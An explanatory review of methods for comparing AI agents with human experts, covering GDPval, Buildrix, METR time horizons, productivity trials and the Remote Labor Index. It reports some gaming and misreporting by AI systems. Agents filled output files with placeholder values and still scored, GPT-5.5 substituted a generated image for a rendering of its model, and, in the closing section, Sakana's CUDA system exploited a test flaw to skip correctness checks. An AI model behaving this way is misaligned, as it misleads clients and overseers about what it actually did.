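*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, recommends that reports with a human baseline disclose how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the evaluators recruited them, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the model's. A report without a baseline should explain why and offer another point of reference. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found that some of the recommended details were missing from all three.

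A human baseline for beam design needs people who design beams for a living, using their usual structural-analysis program. If the agent's instructions state the sag limit and the file format, theirs should too. They also need enough time to finish and a reason to do the job well. A flat fee per task gives them an incentive to hurry, and beating hurried work doesn't show that a model matches an expert's normal standard.

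The number of experts tested matters because their scores vary. Suppose five engineers take a test and score 60, 70, 75, 80 and 95. Their average is 76, but with only five people, the 95 percent confidence interval for the profession's average runs from about 60 to 92. A model that scores 78 did better than three of the five and 17 points worse than the best, and it might be better or worse than the average engineer. A claim that a model is "as good as an expert" should therefore specify whether "expert" means a typical professional, one of the best, or a team whose members check each other's work.

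### The same tasks and the same scoring

The most direct design is to grade people and agents on the same tasks with the same scoring rule. *Buildrix* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) did this for building engineering, with tasks such as fitting a thermal model to a building's measured temperatures or predicting how many people will be inside it the next day. The tasks came from projects that engineers had already completed, and each engineer's result was the human baseline.

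Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI tried eight tasks at three levels of reasoning effort, which produced 143 graded runs. The models averaged 78 points out of 100, and the engineers averaged 84. The average run took nine minutes and cost $0.58, while the engineers reported spending 8 to 160 hours on each task.

The six-point gap is much less certain than it looks, because each task had only one engineer. The engineers scored 27 and 56 on two of the tasks and averaged about 98 on the other six. Without the task that scored 27, their average would be 92. The models' ranking is also odd. Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheapest of the three Claude models, averaged 84, the same as the engineers, while Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive, averaged 76. With only eight tasks, chance could easily produce this ranking.

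The agents met every passing threshold in 79 percent of runs and the engineers in 100 percent, but the way tasks were selected guaranteed the engineers' score. An AI grader wrote a scoring script for each task, and Jiang and colleagues accepted the task only if the engineer's own work passed. The 100 percent therefore can't show how often an engineer would succeed on a new project. The researchers also traced 11 of the agents' 30 failures to problems with the test environment, such as a disabled network connection that kept OpenAI's models from downloading weather data. If all 11 runs had passed, the agents' success rate would have been about 87 percent.

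Another difference was that the engineers had to work out what their projects required, while the agents received a detailed specification that a language model had helped the engineers write afterwards. It defined the files to hand in, the scoring rubric and the passing thresholds. When the agents got the engineers' original requests instead, their average score on seven tasks fell from 75 to 27, and their success rate from 76 to 5 percent. Most of these failures involved reasonable work in a form that the script could not check, such as one combined file instead of seven daily ones, where a human colleague could have asked which was wanted.

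The engineer took a median of 65 minutes to write the specification. At $50 an hour, that is about $54, over 90 times the cost of a run. This is still cheap compared with paying an engineer for a task that takes 8 hours or more, and the firm can reuse the specification for similar jobs. But a fair cost comparison has to include the cost of writing the specification and the time an engineer spends checking the result. Checking matters because several agents that couldn't reach a simulator or a data source filled their files with placeholder values. Nine runs on the weather task did this and still scored 50 points.

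Some of the agents' successes were real improvements on the human work. In a heat pump modelling task, the engineer's method scored 94.4. In eleven runs, agents examined the model's errors at each outdoor temperature, found a cold-weather operating mode that the engineer had missed, and scored at least 99.5.

The results support the claim that agents with complete specifications came fairly close to the engineers' results on eight tasks, but not the broader claim that agents are as good as building engineers. Five of the eight tasks concern operating and controlling buildings, and none involves designing a structure. The engineers may also be unusual, since seven of the tasks came from people who said they build AI agents.

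### Blind preference

Much professional work has no scoring script, so evaluators can ask professionals which of two pieces of work they prefer. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) did this for 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The OpenAI researchers recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience and turned down more than 90 percent of applicants. Each expert contributed tasks based on their own work and the finished product for each, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a CAD file.

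Other professionals from the same occupation then compared unlabeled work from the expert and a model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The main results come from 220 of the tasks, with three attempts per model and three graders for each attempt.

These experts were better qualified than most human baselines require, and the graders could judge qualities that no script measures. But the blinding was imperfect because some models have recognisable writing habits. Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

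Graders also reward good presentation. The best model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, did especially well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Opus 4.1 won 46 percent of comparisons for PDF files but only 14 percent for plain text. The text tasks came from different occupations than the PDF tasks, which may explain part of the difference. An engineering client should still want to know whether a report won because of correct calculations or clearer charts.

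The graders often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues scored a model's win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and measured agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores. Average agreement was 71 percent. Without ties, two graders would agree that often if each independently picked the better work 82 percent of the time. A model whose work was always worse would then still win 18 percent of its comparisons, so grading errors can make a weak model look closer to the experts than it is. The real effect on weak models was probably smaller, because graders agreed more often about those models' work.

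### The newest GDPval scores

In 2025, graders rated 47.6 percent of Opus 4.1's work as good as the expert's or better. The scores have since risen sharply. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives these figures for 2026 models:

| Model | Wins or ties |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* adds that GPT-5.6 did better than GPT-5.5 overall, though the gains varied by kind of work. It gives no score. The results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* don't include GDPval.

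GPT-5.5's score of 84.9 percent is the share of comparisons with professionals that it won or tied, not the share of a professional's job that it can do. The score also depends on how many comparisons end in ties. If a model is exactly as good as the experts and a fifth of the comparisons are ties, it wins 40 percent and loses 40 percent, so its rate of wins or ties is 60 percent. Parity on this measure is therefore above 50 percent whenever some comparisons are ties. Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard also reports wins alone, which is the safer figure for a claim that a model is better than the experts.

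Readers should also check who did the grading. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automatic grader from GPT-5, which agreed with human graders 66 percent of the time. Agreement was lower on work by OpenAI's own stronger models, possibly because models tend to rate their own answers higher. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which uses GDPval to compare the economic value of AI work with its energy use, also uses a language model as the grader. The researchers compared three such graders, and each pair gave the same verdict 72 to 77 percent of the time. This doesn't show that the models judge as professionals would, because all three could make the same mistakes.

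GDPval offers little evidence about any one branch of engineering, because its graded set has only five tasks for each occupation. Even a model that won all five could have a true win rate as low as 57 percent. The occupations include software developers and mechanical engineers, as TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* mentions, and also industrial engineers. In 2025 the models did well on software development, but Opus 4.1 won or tied only 17 percent of its comparisons with industrial engineers, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can already do some work tasks*. That figure is out of date, and the small number of tasks makes it imprecise.

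The tasks also leave out parts of the job. Each comes with full instructions and ends when the model submits its work, so the model never has to question a client or revise a draft. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42 percent of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Buildrix's agents had the same trouble with the engineers' original requests.

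### Human working time

A third design is METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled people. METR first finds out how long each task takes people with the relevant skills. One of the task collections it uses, HCAST, contains 189 tasks and 563 timed human attempts, according to Jiang and colleagues. METR then has the model try the tasks and records whether each attempt succeeds.

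Longer tasks usually have a lower success rate, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve called a logistic curve. The chance of success, *P*, on a task that takes a person time *t* is

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the 50 percent time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1/2. Taking logarithms gives ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *b*(ln *h* − ln *t*), a straight line in the logarithm of task length. Each doubling of the length therefore cuts the odds of success by the same proportion, whether the task grows from 5 to 10 minutes or from 5 to 10 hours. To find the 80 percent horizon, METR reads off the length at which *P* is 0.8.

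The two horizons can be far apart. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes. These two figures determine the whole curve. At 80 percent the odds of success are 4 to 1, so *b* is ln 4 / ln(289/27), or about 0.58, and each doubling of task length cuts the odds by a third. The table gives the curve's predictions and the chance of completing five different tasks of the same length in a row.

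| Human working time | One task | Five in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 88% | 52% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 33% |
| 1 hour | 72% | 19% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 3% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 0.4% |

A manager who reads a headline giving only the longer horizon could assign the model half-day tasks and find that half of them fail. The curve also implies that tasks would have to be about two minutes long for the model to succeed 95 percent of the time. The two-minute figure is a long extrapolation, and a few broken tasks in the test would distort it.

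METR calculates a model's time horizon from how long tasks take people and how often the model passes them, so a horizon of five hours doesn't mean that the model works for five hours or is as good as a person who does. The horizon also depends on which people METR timed. An engineer who knows a program well may take 10 minutes to fix a bug that takes a newcomer an hour, and using the newcomer's time would make the same model's horizon look longer.

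METR's more recent estimates have reached the limit of what its tasks can measure. Jiang and colleagues cite evaluations from early 2026 with a success rate of about 50 percent on software tasks that take skilled engineers about 12 hours. METR regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and two of its three disputed figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are far above that.

Task length is also only a partial guide to difficulty. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. In October 2026, the rate was 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent for tasks that would take four to eight. By type of task, it was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. A single horizon for "research" or "engineering" would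 hide this difference.

### How much a few runs can prove

The last column of the time-horizon table shows the chance that an agent succeeds at all five of five independent tasks. If it has an 80 percent chance on each task, its chance of completing all five is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of completing all five, it needs to succeed about 96 percent of the time on each.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid for five different jobs drawn at random from the same kind of work, but it can be wrong for five attempts at one job, because a model may fail repeatedly on the same few jobs. Evaluators should therefore publish the results of repeated attempts at each job.

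Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty even about a single success rate. In EngiWorld, the best model completed two of the 24 tasks that required several programs, or 8.3 percent. The usual formula for a 95 percent interval, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives a range from −3 to 19 percent, which can't be right because no success rate is negative. Wilson's formula works better when successes are rare. For *s* successes in *n* tasks, the ends of the interval are

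(*s* + 1.92 ± 1.96√(*s*(*n* − *s*)/*n* + 0.96)) / (*n* + 3.84)

With 2 successes in 24, the interval runs from about 2 to 26 percent, so the test can't distinguish an agent that almost always fails from one that succeeds on a quarter of such projects. It does rule out a 50 percent success rate with fair confidence.

Repeating the same tasks adds less information than testing new ones. Buildrix's 143 runs cover eight tasks, with about 18 runs each. If the results of two runs on the same task correlate at 0.5, the 143 runs carry about as much information as 15 independent runs (143/(1 + 17 × 0.5)). The 95 percent interval around the agents' 79 percent success rate would then be roughly 54 to 92 percent, compared with about 72 to 85 percent if all 143 runs were independent.

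### Rare failures behind a good average

An agent's average score can match an expert's even when its worst results are far below the expert's. Suppose an engineer's beams are always safe but 5 percent heavier than necessary, and a grader gives each one 95 marks out of 100. An agent designs perfect beams 98 times out of 100, and the other two collapse. The agent averages 98 marks and beats the engineer in 98 percent of blind comparisons, but no firm would prefer its work.

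Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals how bad GPT-5's work was when it lost to the expert's. Most often they rated it acceptable but weaker. In about 29 percent of ratings they judged it unfit for use, including the roughly 3 percent of ratings in which they judged it catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended something that would injure someone. GPT-5 lost about 61 percent of its comparisons, so just under 2 percent of all its work was catastrophic by this measure. At that rate, a firm that gave it 50 tasks would have about a 60 percent chance of getting at least one catastrophic result.

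These failures can change whether the model saves money. On average, an expert's work on a GDPval task cost $361 and reviewing the model's version cost $86, while running GPT-5 cost less than a dollar. Counting only the expert's work and the model's run, GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper. But if an expert reviews each result and redoes the 61 percent that fall short, the average cost is about $307, or 1.18 times cheaper than having the expert do every task. With GPT-5.5, 84.9 percent of results would not need redoing, so using it would be about 2.5 times cheaper if the other costs stayed the same.

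Neither ratio includes the cost of catastrophic mistakes that the reviewer misses, a limitation that Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-5 saved about $54 per task. If reviewers caught nine in ten catastrophic results, they would still miss one in about every 550 tasks, and an average loss of $30,000 per miss would cancel the saving. A faulty bridge calculation could cost far more than $30,000.

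Ordinary benchmarks are too small to rule out rare catastrophic failures. An agent that fails catastrophically once in 100 tasks has a 5 percent chance of completing 300 tasks without such a failure. An evaluator therefore needs about 300 clean runs on different tasks to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent, but GDPval's graded set has only 220 tasks. Testing the conditions most likely to cause a dangerous failure, such as unusual loads or missing data, is usually more efficient than adding ordinary tasks.

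Experts also make catastrophic mistakes, but GDPval doesn't measure how often. The second group of professionals rated the severity of GPT-5's losing work but not of the experts' losing work, so nobody can tell from these ratings whether the model was more dangerous than the experts. To justify "as good as an expert" for work where one error can kill someone, an evaluator would have to count the severe failures that remain in both the model's and the experts' work after the usual checks for each.

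## Do good test results carry over to real work?

A benchmark measures the work an agent hands in, but an employer wants to know how the agent affects the whole job. Suppose an agent takes 10 minutes to write a correct program that would take an engineer an hour. If the engineer also spends 20 minutes explaining the task, 25 checking the program and 15 fitting it into the rest of the product, the job takes 70 minutes, 10 more than it would have without the agent, even though the agent passes the benchmark.

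Researchers have to study people at work to measure the whole job. In a randomized trial, chance decides which tasks people do with AI, so the tasks done with and without it should be about equally hard. In a field study, researchers follow people in their ordinary jobs as they start using AI tools. This can show what happens across a whole company over many months, but people choose when to start and how much to use the tools, and keen users may already have been more productive.

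| Design | Question it answers | What it controls for | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Can the agent do this task? | The task, the tools and the grading | It leaves out the people and the work around the task |
| Randomized trial | Do people finish sooner with AI? | Differences between tasks or people | People who won't work without AI stay away |
| Field study | What changes in an organisation over time? | Lasting differences between people, and changes that affect everyone | People who adopt AI may change how they work for other reasons |

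### Experienced programmers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomized trial at METR between February and June 2025. Sixteen programmers did 246 tasks on large open-source programs that they had worked on for an average of five years. They chose the tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. When they could, they were allowed any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

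Tasks took 19 percent longer when the programmers could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Economics experts predicted a saving of 39 percent, and machine learning experts predicted 38 percent. The programmers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was mainly about AI's effect. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a tool saves time.

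Becker and colleagues defined the tasks before randomly choosing which ones allowed AI, because AI can inflate other measures of output, such as the lines of code or pull requests (proposed changes to a program) counted in earlier field experiments. When METR's programmers could use AI, they wrote 47 percent more lines for each hour they had expected a task to take. A study that counted lines would have found a large gain, even though the tools slowed the programmers down.

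The researchers examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI. They knew the programs very well, so they needed less help, and the slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best. The programs were large and complex, averaging over a million lines. The AI was unreliable, and the programmers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. It also lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. The study was too small to establish how much each cause mattered, and Becker and colleagues warned that AI might well speed up work on small new programs or unfamiliar ones.

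The trial is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have improved so much. A second trial, which began in August 2025, involved 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). With AI, the returning programmers took 18 percent less time, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new recruits took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

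METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for four of them but doesn't help with the rest. The true saving is 20 percent. If the programmer holds back three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will show a saving of only 7 percent.

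METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made programmers choosier. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running and then couldn't say how long the original task had taken. METR believes that AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. It is considering randomizing people instead of tasks, which would stop participants from holding tasks back but might drive away even more of those who rely on AI.

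### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 programmers and 196,212 pull requests. Active programmers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

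AI may not have caused the whole increase, since everyone was under pressure to meet the target. He and colleagues therefore compared each programmer's output before and after adopting AI, then adjusted for the change among coworkers whose use of AI had stayed the same. If one programmer's output rises by 50 percent and comparable coworkers' output rises by 20 percent, the estimated effect of AI is 1.5/1.2 = 1.25, a gain of 25 percent.

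Their main estimate is that AI raised a programmer's output by 46 percent at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026. Output rose by about 12 percent when a programmer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came with continued use. The later gain is less certain, since productive programmers may use AI more because they have more work to do. Two methods that compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI put the average gain at about 14 and 18 percent, and neither figure was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. The evidence that AI raised output is stronger than the evidence for any particular figure.

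The records suggest that people didn't respond to the pull request target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in repositories created since 2022 and by 12 percent in older ones, though the 12 percent could be due to chance. The weaker result in older repositories is consistent with the slowdown METR found in large programs that averaged about ten years old.

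The extra code had to go through review. The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, but its reviewers rose to only 1.5 times theirs, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. Because volume also grew, about nine times as many pull requests as before received no human review. Automated review spread from about 19 to 84 percent of pull requests.

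The remaining human reviews also became less thorough. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before AI. People's capacity for careful reading stayed about the same, and they did not carefully review most of the additional code.

So far, this has not visibly reduced quality. Programmers did not undo a larger share of changes after adopting AI, and soon after merging an AI-written change, they were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. But these measures cover short periods and could miss security holes, service failures or code that becomes hard to maintain. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed their tests, so a fall in careful review could matter a lot.

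The company was also an unusually favourable place to use AI, because it set no limit on spending and had many new repositories. Its spending on Claude Code, the main tool, reached $856 per programmer in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request. He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what a typical company could expect.

Studies have found different effects of AI-written code on the review process. At this company, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to merging, but went through no more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-written code. It also cites research finding that many AI-written pull requests receive no review, so those that do may not be typical.

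### From written code to software in use

Output can rise at one stage of a job without rising at the next. Suppose a team writes 20 code changes a week and its reviewers can handle 20. If AI doubles the number of changes written, the backlog of unreviewed changes grows by 20 a week, and the team releases no more software than before. To release more, it has to add reviewers, review less carefully or automate part of the reviewing.

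*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found this pattern in data on more than 100,000 programmers who use GitHub. The study compared programmers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who had not, and measured their commits, which are saved sets of code changes. Autocomplete tools, which suggest the next few lines, raised the number of commits by 40 percent. The cumulative gain reached 140 percent with agents that work alongside a programmer and 180 percent with agents that work on their own.

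The gains were much smaller at later stages. According to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, the additional coding led to 50 percent more projects but only 30 percent more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the researchers found a moderate rise in the number of new apps but no rise in total use. Releases are an imperfect measure, because one can contain more improvements than another. But if AI had made programmers several times more useful to the public, people would probably be using more software.

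Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by how poorly AI can substitute for the human parts of the work, such as deciding what to build and checking that it is ready. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. A very high value means that more of one input can easily make up for less of the other, and zero means that it can't make up for it at all. Their estimate is 0.25. A standard formula with that elasticity, and with equal weight on both inputs for the sake of illustration, is

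output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is the work done by AI, *H* is the work done by people, and both start at 1. If *A* rises by 180 percent to 2.8 and *H* stays the same, output rises by only 24 percent. Even an unlimited amount of AI work would raise it by no more than 26 percent. If the two inputs were perfect substitutes, the same increase in *A* would raise output by 90 percent.

By the same formula, if a company also increased the human work at the bottleneck by half, output would rise by about 80 percent instead of 24. A company that gives its programmers AI agents may therefore gain more from adding reviewers and testers than from buying a better agent.

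### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is still a benchmark, but it uses complete projects that clients would pay for. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI recruited 358 freelancers, collected 550 projects, mostly past jobs, and kept 240 after checking and filtering (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). Each project includes a written brief, the necessary files, and a professional's finished work. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average, and half cost $200 or less.

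Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the percentage of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three evaluators judge each project and the majority decides. The paper reports that evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time, but chance alone could produce a rate that high. The best agents at first completed only 2.5 percent of the projects, and two evaluators who each accepted 2.5 percent of the work at random would agree about 95 percent of the time.

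The best rate has risen quickly since the benchmark's release in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 led the 10 November ranking with 41.3 percent, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. Claude Opus 5.5 had 21.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra 20.8 percent. With 240 projects, the 95 percent interval around the leader's score runs from about 35 to 48 percent, so its lead is unlikely to be chance.

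Part of the rise comes from better elicitation, meaning how the agents were set up and run. The first agents could spend up to $30 on each project. In the mid-2026 tests, the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and agents had up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that a separate critic agent also inspected each piece of work and sent it back for improvement. These arrangements make sense for real work, but they make it hard to tell how much of the progress came from the models.

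The architecture and CAD projects show how an agent's work can fall short of a professional standard. In one project, the agent receives a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements of a home. It has to draw a clean plan with dimensions, suggest furniture layouts and produce realistic pictures of a new bathroom. In another, it has to remodel an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5 did better than earlier models on both, but the Center for AI Safety judged neither result acceptable as finished work. The ring looked good at first, but the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded.

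GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering its 3D model. The model was misshapen and had no surface materials. A client who looked only at the picture might accept the job, even though a builder could not work from the model.

An automated judge made similar mistakes. The Center for AI Safety built one that opens and inspects the files, and adjusted it to match human verdicts on four older models. The judge then accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators accepted 6.3 percent and 8.3 percent. It ranked the models in nearly the right order but greatly overstated how much finished work they could do.

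A model can match professionals on one set of well-paid tasks and fail almost completely on another. GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9 percent of its comparisons with professionals on GDPval but scored 6.3 percent on RLI. RLI's projects take people longer and more often involve drawings, 3D models, sound or video, while many GDPval tasks call for a document or a spreadsheet.

Task length doesn't explain the difference by itself. On METR's software tasks, models do worse as the tasks get longer, but on RLI their success rate doesn't fall as the projects take people longer. Models fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, yet finish some illustrations in minutes that would take a person hours. A time horizon measured on software is therefore a poor predictor of how models will do at other kinds of professional work.

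The 41.3 percent covers many kinds of work, so it is not a success rate for architecture or mechanical engineering. Audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval were among the easier categories. According to Welingelichte Kringen, the hardest projects included those with many files that have to agree, such as building drawings or a 3D model of a house. EngiWorld's agents also had trouble keeping several files consistent.

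RLI also excludes physical labour, work that requires talking with a client, and projects whose results take a long time to appear. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on RLI and similar benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness. But they argue that the tasks are so clearly defined and self-contained that even high scores would not show that AI could take over a whole profession.

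### Research work

Organisations can learn more about how well agents do a particular job by testing them on it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested models on work its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to find the background information and use the tools they needed, and Epoch held them to the standards it expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65 percent of the marks. That average isn't the share of tasks they finished, and it doesn't show how much work was left for a person. In an earlier attempt, a senior researcher at Epoch gave AI several of his own tasks, and it failed them all.

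In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. An agent can write the software for an experiment and run it without being able to choose the right experiment or draw a sound conclusion from the results.

Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and the authors may have preferred their own approach to the problem. The study is still useful because it separates an agent's ability to do research engineering from its ability to do research, which people often conflate. In these projects, the agent may be able to do the engineering even though it can't do the research.

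### Physical work

Physical engineering adds difficulties that software and freelance projects mostly avoid. One is tacit knowledge, which people use in their work but have never written down. METR's programmers complained that AI lacked this kind of knowledge even about software, where it could read the code. A machinist may know that one machine cuts slightly too deep after an hour's use, or that a certain supplier's sheets arrive a little bent. An agent that has only the drawings can't take these facts into account.

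Materials also change shape during manufacture. Suppose the screw posts in a plastic case for a circuit board should be 80 millimetres apart. If the plastic shrinks by 0.5 percent as it cools and the designer of the mould forgot to allow for this, the posts will end up 0.4 millimetres too close together. Screws 3 millimetres thick and 3.2-millimetre holes in the board allow an error of only about 0.2 millimetres, so the board won't fit. A grader that measured only the CAD model would miss the problem, because the posts are in the right place there.

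Parts that are each within tolerance, the permitted variation in size, can still fail to fit together. Suppose a product holds a stack of five plates, each up to 0.1 millimetres too thick or too thin, in a housing with 0.3 millimetres of spare room. If the errors are random and independent, they mostly cancel out, and fewer than one product in 10,000 will fail to fit. But if a worn tool makes every plate 0.08 millimetres too thick, each plate will pass inspection, yet every stack will be 0.4 millimetres too thick and won't fit. To decide how much spare room to leave, the designer needs to know whether the factory's errors tend to cancel out or add up.

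EngDesign, SimuVerity and EngiWorld tested only files and simulations, so someone still has to build and measure a finished product to show that it works. A laboratory with no stake in the result should take the measurements, and any comparison with an engineer's design should use the same materials, workshop and loads. Whoever reports the results should also disclose how much people changed the agent's design before it could be made, since a skilled machinist can correct a poor drawing without telling anyone.

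One working prototype is weak evidence of reliability. If ten copies of a bracket all hold the required load, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Building hundreds of copies is expensive, so engineers also test parts beyond their intended load to see how much stronger they are than required. But these tests only measure the reliability of one design, and someone would have to build and test many different designs to learn how reliably the agent designs brackets.

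The closest randomized evidence about AI and physical work is a biology trial with 153 novices in a laboratory, published in February 2026 by a different team, also led by a researcher named Hong. Of the novices who could use mid-2025 language models, 5.2 percent succeeded on the main outcome, compared with 6.6 percent of those who could not. Access to the models produced no detectable benefit on that measure.

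The trial doesn't rule out that the models helped. These percentages correspond to roughly four successes in one group and five in the other, which was about the same size. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, so AI could have nearly doubled the success rate. When almost everyone fails, a trial of this size can't measure small improvements, and it may miss progress on the steps that lead up to success.

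The trial is only weak evidence about engineering. Laboratory biology and machine building both depend on manual skill and on noticing when something has gone wrong, so the result is a reason to doubt that good written answers automatically lead to good physical work. But trained technicians might benefit more than novices because they can carry out the advice, or less because they already know most of it. The models in the trial are also more than a year old. A direct test would have technicians make the same part with or without help from a current model, and someone who didn't know which parts were made with help would measure them.

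## How can a particular claim be checked?

Readers can often learn a lot about a claim about an AI system from what the developer has published, even though few of them can test it with a randomized trial or a prototype. The procedure below starts with the easiest checks, so a reader can stop as soon as one gives a clear answer.

1. Restate the claim in testable form, with its system, tasks, conditions, standard of success and reliability.
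2. Find out who measured the result and who gains if people believe it.
3. Get the artifact, along with everything a stranger would need to run it.
4. Look for an ordinary explanation. The grader may be faulty, the solution may already be public, people may have helped, or the developer may have shown only the best of many attempts.
5. Compare the result with a strong conventional method.
6. Repeat the test on new tasks.
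7. State the narrowest conclusion that survives.

Knowing who gains from a claim helps a reader decide which parts of it most need outside confirmation. A financial interest doesn't make the claim false. Most people who know enough to measure a system have some stake in the result, and so do many critics.

Step 4 matters most when the evidence is a single impressive demonstration. If a system succeeds at one project in ten and its developer tries it on 20 projects, the developer has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one success to show, so a reader has to ask how many attempts there were.

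### Sakana AI's CUDA engineer

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most of the calculation in AI. CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming GPUs. Sakana said the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, according to Hackster's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

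The claim becomes more modest when restated with a range of tasks and a success rate. By Sakana's own figures, the system found faster kernels for 186 of 250 tasks, and the median speed-up among those was 1.52 times. At that rate, an operation that took 10 milliseconds would take 6.6. Speed-ups of 50 times or more came from particular operations.

Sakana had measured its own product, but it also published the kernels, so anyone with a suitable GPU could test them. Within days, a reader who posts as main_horse tested them and found that the system had cheated. The company's statement, reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), credits this reader. A flaw in the test program had let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, compares this to a student marking their own homework.

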